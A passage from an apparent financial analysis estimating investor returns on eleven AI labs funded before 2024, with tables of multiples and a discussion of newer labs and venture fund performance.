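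Aleph Alpha gave up building foundation models in mid-2024, The Logic reports, and is now merging with Cohere. Its shareholders are to receive about 10 percent of a combined company worth roughly $20 billion, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. The Decoder reports that they will get one Cohere share for every nine Aleph Alpha shares. The Next Web puts Aleph Alpha's valuation in November 2023 at about $3 billion, so an investor who bought at that valuation would end up with shares worth about 0.7 times what they paid, and those shares would be hard to sell.

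Cohere and Mistral have done well without catching the leaders. Cohere's new round values it at $20.5 billion before the new money, about three times its valuation a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026). Mistral announced €3 billion of new investment in September 2026 in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts the company's valuation at €21.3 billion, or €18.3 billion before the new money.

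The valuations of Cohere and Mistral may be weaker evidence of future profits than Anthropic's share price is. Canada agreed to put up to $1.14 billion into Cohere, which will keep its headquarters there and invest about $1.2 billion in Canadian computing infrastructure. Mistral's investors include Luxembourg and the French state bank Bpifrance. Governments that want an alternative to American suppliers can reasonably accept a lower financial return than a pension fund would. Cohere's $20.5 billion valuation is about 85 times its 2025 revenue of $240 million, although Cohere says its recurring revenue has since grown by more than 165 percent in a year.

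### The inputs

The multiples below are for someone who bought in the latest priced round before 2024. Anthropic is valued at its listing price of $83 a share. The range for OpenAI is Microsoft's paper multiple, from Microsoft's own figure in October 2025 to the upper limit at the March 2026 price. The money raised includes Microsoft's full commitment to OpenAI, some of which it had yet to pay, and excludes the notes that Amazon and Google bought from Anthropic in 2023.

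| Lab | Raised by end of 2023 | Multiple | Form of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.6 billion | 28x | Quoted shares |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion | 10x to 15x | Private valuation |
| xAI | $0.13 billion | 4x to 10x | Quoted SpaceX shares |
| Mistral | $0.53 billion | 6x to 8x | Private valuation |
| Cohere | $0.45 billion | 5x to 7x | Private valuation |
| Character.AI | $0.19 billion | 2.5x | Cash |
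| Inflection | $1.5 billion | 0.4x to 1.1x | Cash |
| Adept | $0.41 billion | About 1x | Cash |
| Aleph Alpha | $0.13 billion | 0.7x | Cohere shares, if the merger closes |
| AI21 | $0.34 billion | 0x to 0.3x | Mostly unrealized |
| Stability AI | $0.17 billion | 0x to 0.2x | Private valuation |

Three of the ranges are estimates. Investors valued Mistral at about €1.9 billion in December 2023 and Cohere at about $2.2 billion in June 2023. The estimates are based on the assumption that later share sales and staff awards left those investors with 60 to 80 percent of their original percentage stake, and that Aleph Alpha's shareholders then receive a tenth of Cohere. For comparison, investors who bought Anthropic shares in March 2025 kept 67 percent of their original percentage stake after three rounds.

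The xAI range is closer to a guess because no share price is public for the money it raised in 2023. Investors who bought in December 2024 had at most 4.4 times their money by the time SpaceX listed, and the first investors presumably paid a lower price. This uncertainty affects the portfolio that puts equal sums into each lab, but hardly affects the one weighted by money raised, because xAI had raised so little by the end of 2023.

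### The group's multiple

If each lab receives the same amount, the group's multiple is the average of the eleven labs' multiples. The other method puts more money into the labs that had raised more. For both methods, the low end assumes the worst value in every range and the high end assumes the best, so the true multiple is probably somewhere in between.

| Portfolio | Equal sums | In proportion to money raised |
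|---|---|---|
| All eleven labs | 5.2x to 6.7x | 11x to 14x |
| Without Anthropic, the best performer | 3.0x to 4.6x | 8x to 12x |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | 2.2x to 3.4x | 2.0x to 3.0x |

An equal investment in all eleven labs earned roughly 60 to 70 percent a year over about three and a half years. No broad stock index came close, so the public market equivalent would be far above 1. The failures cost little by comparison, since the group's multiple would have risen by less than 0.2x if AI21 and Stability AI had returned all the money invested in them.

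Weighting by money raised gives a higher figure because OpenAI and Anthropic had attracted 80 percent of the $19.5 billion. This reflects well on the investors of 2023, who put most of their money into the companies that later produced the gains. But two thirds of the total was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, so the weighted result depends largely on one company's decision.

Equal investments in the nine labs other than Anthropic and OpenAI still returned 2.2x to 3.4x, or at least 25 percent a year. More than three quarters of that value comes from xAI, Mistral and Cohere. The other six together returned 0.8x to 1.0x. The result for the nine therefore depends on SpaceX's share price, which determines the value of the xAI stake, and on private valuations of Mistral and Cohere that governments and industrial companies helped to set.

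The median lab is Character.AI, at 2.5x, while early-stage venture investments usually have a median at or below 1x. One reason for the higher median is that large technology companies wanted the researchers badly enough to repay the investors.

Adding the missing labs could lower the average. If five more had qualified and all had returned nothing, the multiple on equal investments in each lab would be 3.6x to 4.6x. That assumption is pessimistic, since some of the Chinese labs have probably done well.

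### How much the date matters

Little of the gain is in cash. For each dollar spread equally over the eleven labs, the investor has received 35 to 42 cents, all from the three licence-and-hire deals. Quoted shares in Anthropic and SpaceX account for another $2.90 to $3.50, and private valuations for the remaining $2.00 to $2.80.

The same investor would have seen a much smaller result in March 2025, when Anthropic's shares were worth only 1.9 times what buyers had paid in October 2023. With Anthropic at that price and every other lab at its latest value, the group's multiple would be 2.9x to 4.3x. With Anthropic at $123.20, its highest share price by 4 December 2026, the multiple would be 6.4x to 7.9x. Most of the difference between a good result and a very high one therefore comes from the rise in Anthropic's share price over twenty months.

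The purchase date matters just as much. If the investor had bought Anthropic in May 2023 instead of October, the multiple on that investment would have been 74x, and the group's multiple would have been 9.4x to 10.9x.

Investors who waited for more evidence still made money, but their returns depended even more on Anthropic. An investment in xAI in December 2024 returned at most 4.4x. Investments in Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2025 returned at most 14.8x and 2.4x, and investments in Mistral and Cohere in September 2025 returned at most 1.6x and 2.6x. These multiples average about 5.2x, or about 2.8x without Anthropic. This second list also benefits from hindsight, because it leaves out the labs that had stopped raising money by then.

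The eleven labs' fortunes are linked, so they count as only a few independent bets. Their return shows that failures don't always wipe out the gains in this business, but an investor can't tell from it whether 5x was the likely result in 2023 or a lucky one.

### Labs founded since 2024

Investors have since put far more money into new labs with much less to show. They valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in April 2025. Three months later they valued Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, at $12 billion. Neither had a product on sale at the time. Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos leads with Vik Bajaj, raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation in 2026, according to Rallies' *Bezos-Led Prometheus Raises $12B, Amazon Secures $40M–$80M InterDigital License*.

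Including these companies in the group would distort its return. Adding Reflection AI alone, with its paper multiple of up to 46x, would raise the group's multiple on equal sums invested in each company from 5.2x–6.7x to 8.6x–10x. Reflection AI, which had not yet shipped its flagship model, would then contribute more to the return than Anthropic, which has tens of billions of dollars in revenue and a market price.

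The older group gives some idea of what could happen to the new labs, but the new labs have raised so much that a rescue on the same terms would be harder. Prometheus raised $12 billion in one round, three times what the nine labs other than OpenAI and Anthropic had raised in total by the end of 2023. A deal as large as Google's with Character.AI would return less than a quarter of that. A buyer might pay more for a stronger team, but it wouldn't have to refund the investors to hire that team. The refund cost Amazon a few hundred million dollars for Adept, and would cost many billions for a lab like Prometheus.

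Success would also have to be larger. To match the older group's 5x return, an investor who buys into Prometheus at a $41 billion valuation needs it to reach $205 billion, before dilution. That is about ten times what Cohere is worth today, after seven years.

### What venture funds have earned from the boom

A high combined return from the labs doesn't mean most venture funds did well. Commonfund, which manages money for endowments and other institutions, found that the top 1 percent of venture-backed exits since 2023 produced roughly 80 percent of all exit value. Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Are Making Other AI Bets Feel Like Second Prize* reports that the share falls to about 45 percent without SpaceX.

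Those two percentages imply that SpaceX alone supplied about 64 percent of all exit value in the period. If the total is 100 and SpaceX is 64, the rest of the top group is 16, which is about 45 percent of the remaining 36. Exit value counts the whole company, including the large part that Elon Musk and employees own, so it overstates what venture funds made. It also doesn't account for what investors paid.

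Recent funds have reported good returns so far, but most of the gains are unrealized. AllMind's *AI startups are eating the venture industry*, a brief summary of Carta data, says that funds raised in 2023 and 2024 had the highest yearly returns, while returns were declining for funds raised from 2017 to 2020. A young fund's yearly return can be very misleading. For example, Anthropic's share price rose between February and May 2026 at a yearly rate of over 2,500 percent. The older funds have had time for such early gains to fade, and they made most of their investments before the labs began to grow rapidly.

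Cash payouts remain slow, and even Anthropic's listing barely helped, since the venture firms sold almost nothing in the offering.

Many funds had no stake in the best labs. Terrats writes that they missed the early rounds because the labs had no revenue and no comparable companies to judge them by, and that the later rounds were too large for the funds. A fund that backed labs in 2023 could easily have picked the wrong ones. If it had chosen three of the eleven at random, it would have had a 73 percent chance of missing Anthropic and a 51 percent chance of missing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

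Large funds have more chance of getting in, and they are attracting most of the new money. Terrats cites PitchBook data showing that US funds of $500 million or more made up only 6 percent of the funds closed in the first three quarters of 2026 but took 78 percent of the capital. A simple example shows how this can produce a high average and a poor typical result:

| Type of fund | Number | Size of each | Money in labs | Multiple before fees |
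|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | $1 billion | Half, returning 5x | 3.05x |
| Small | 90 | $100 million | None | 1.1x |
| All money together | 100 | $19 billion in total | About a quarter | 2.1x |

In this example, every investment outside the labs returns 1.1x. The venture industry as a whole doubles its money, but nine funds in ten earn almost nothing. The yearly fees described earlier leave $80 of every $100 to invest, so the small funds' investors would get back $88 for every $100 they put in.

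Even the venture industry's total leaves out the largest winners. Amazon and Google hold about $316 billion of Anthropic stock, nearly four times the combined stakes of Menlo, Lightspeed, Iconiq and Sound, and Microsoft has most of the gain on OpenAI's early funding. A pension fund that spread its money across venture managers in 2023 got at most a small share of these gains. It may well have earned more from the labs through the Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet shares in its ordinary stock portfolio.
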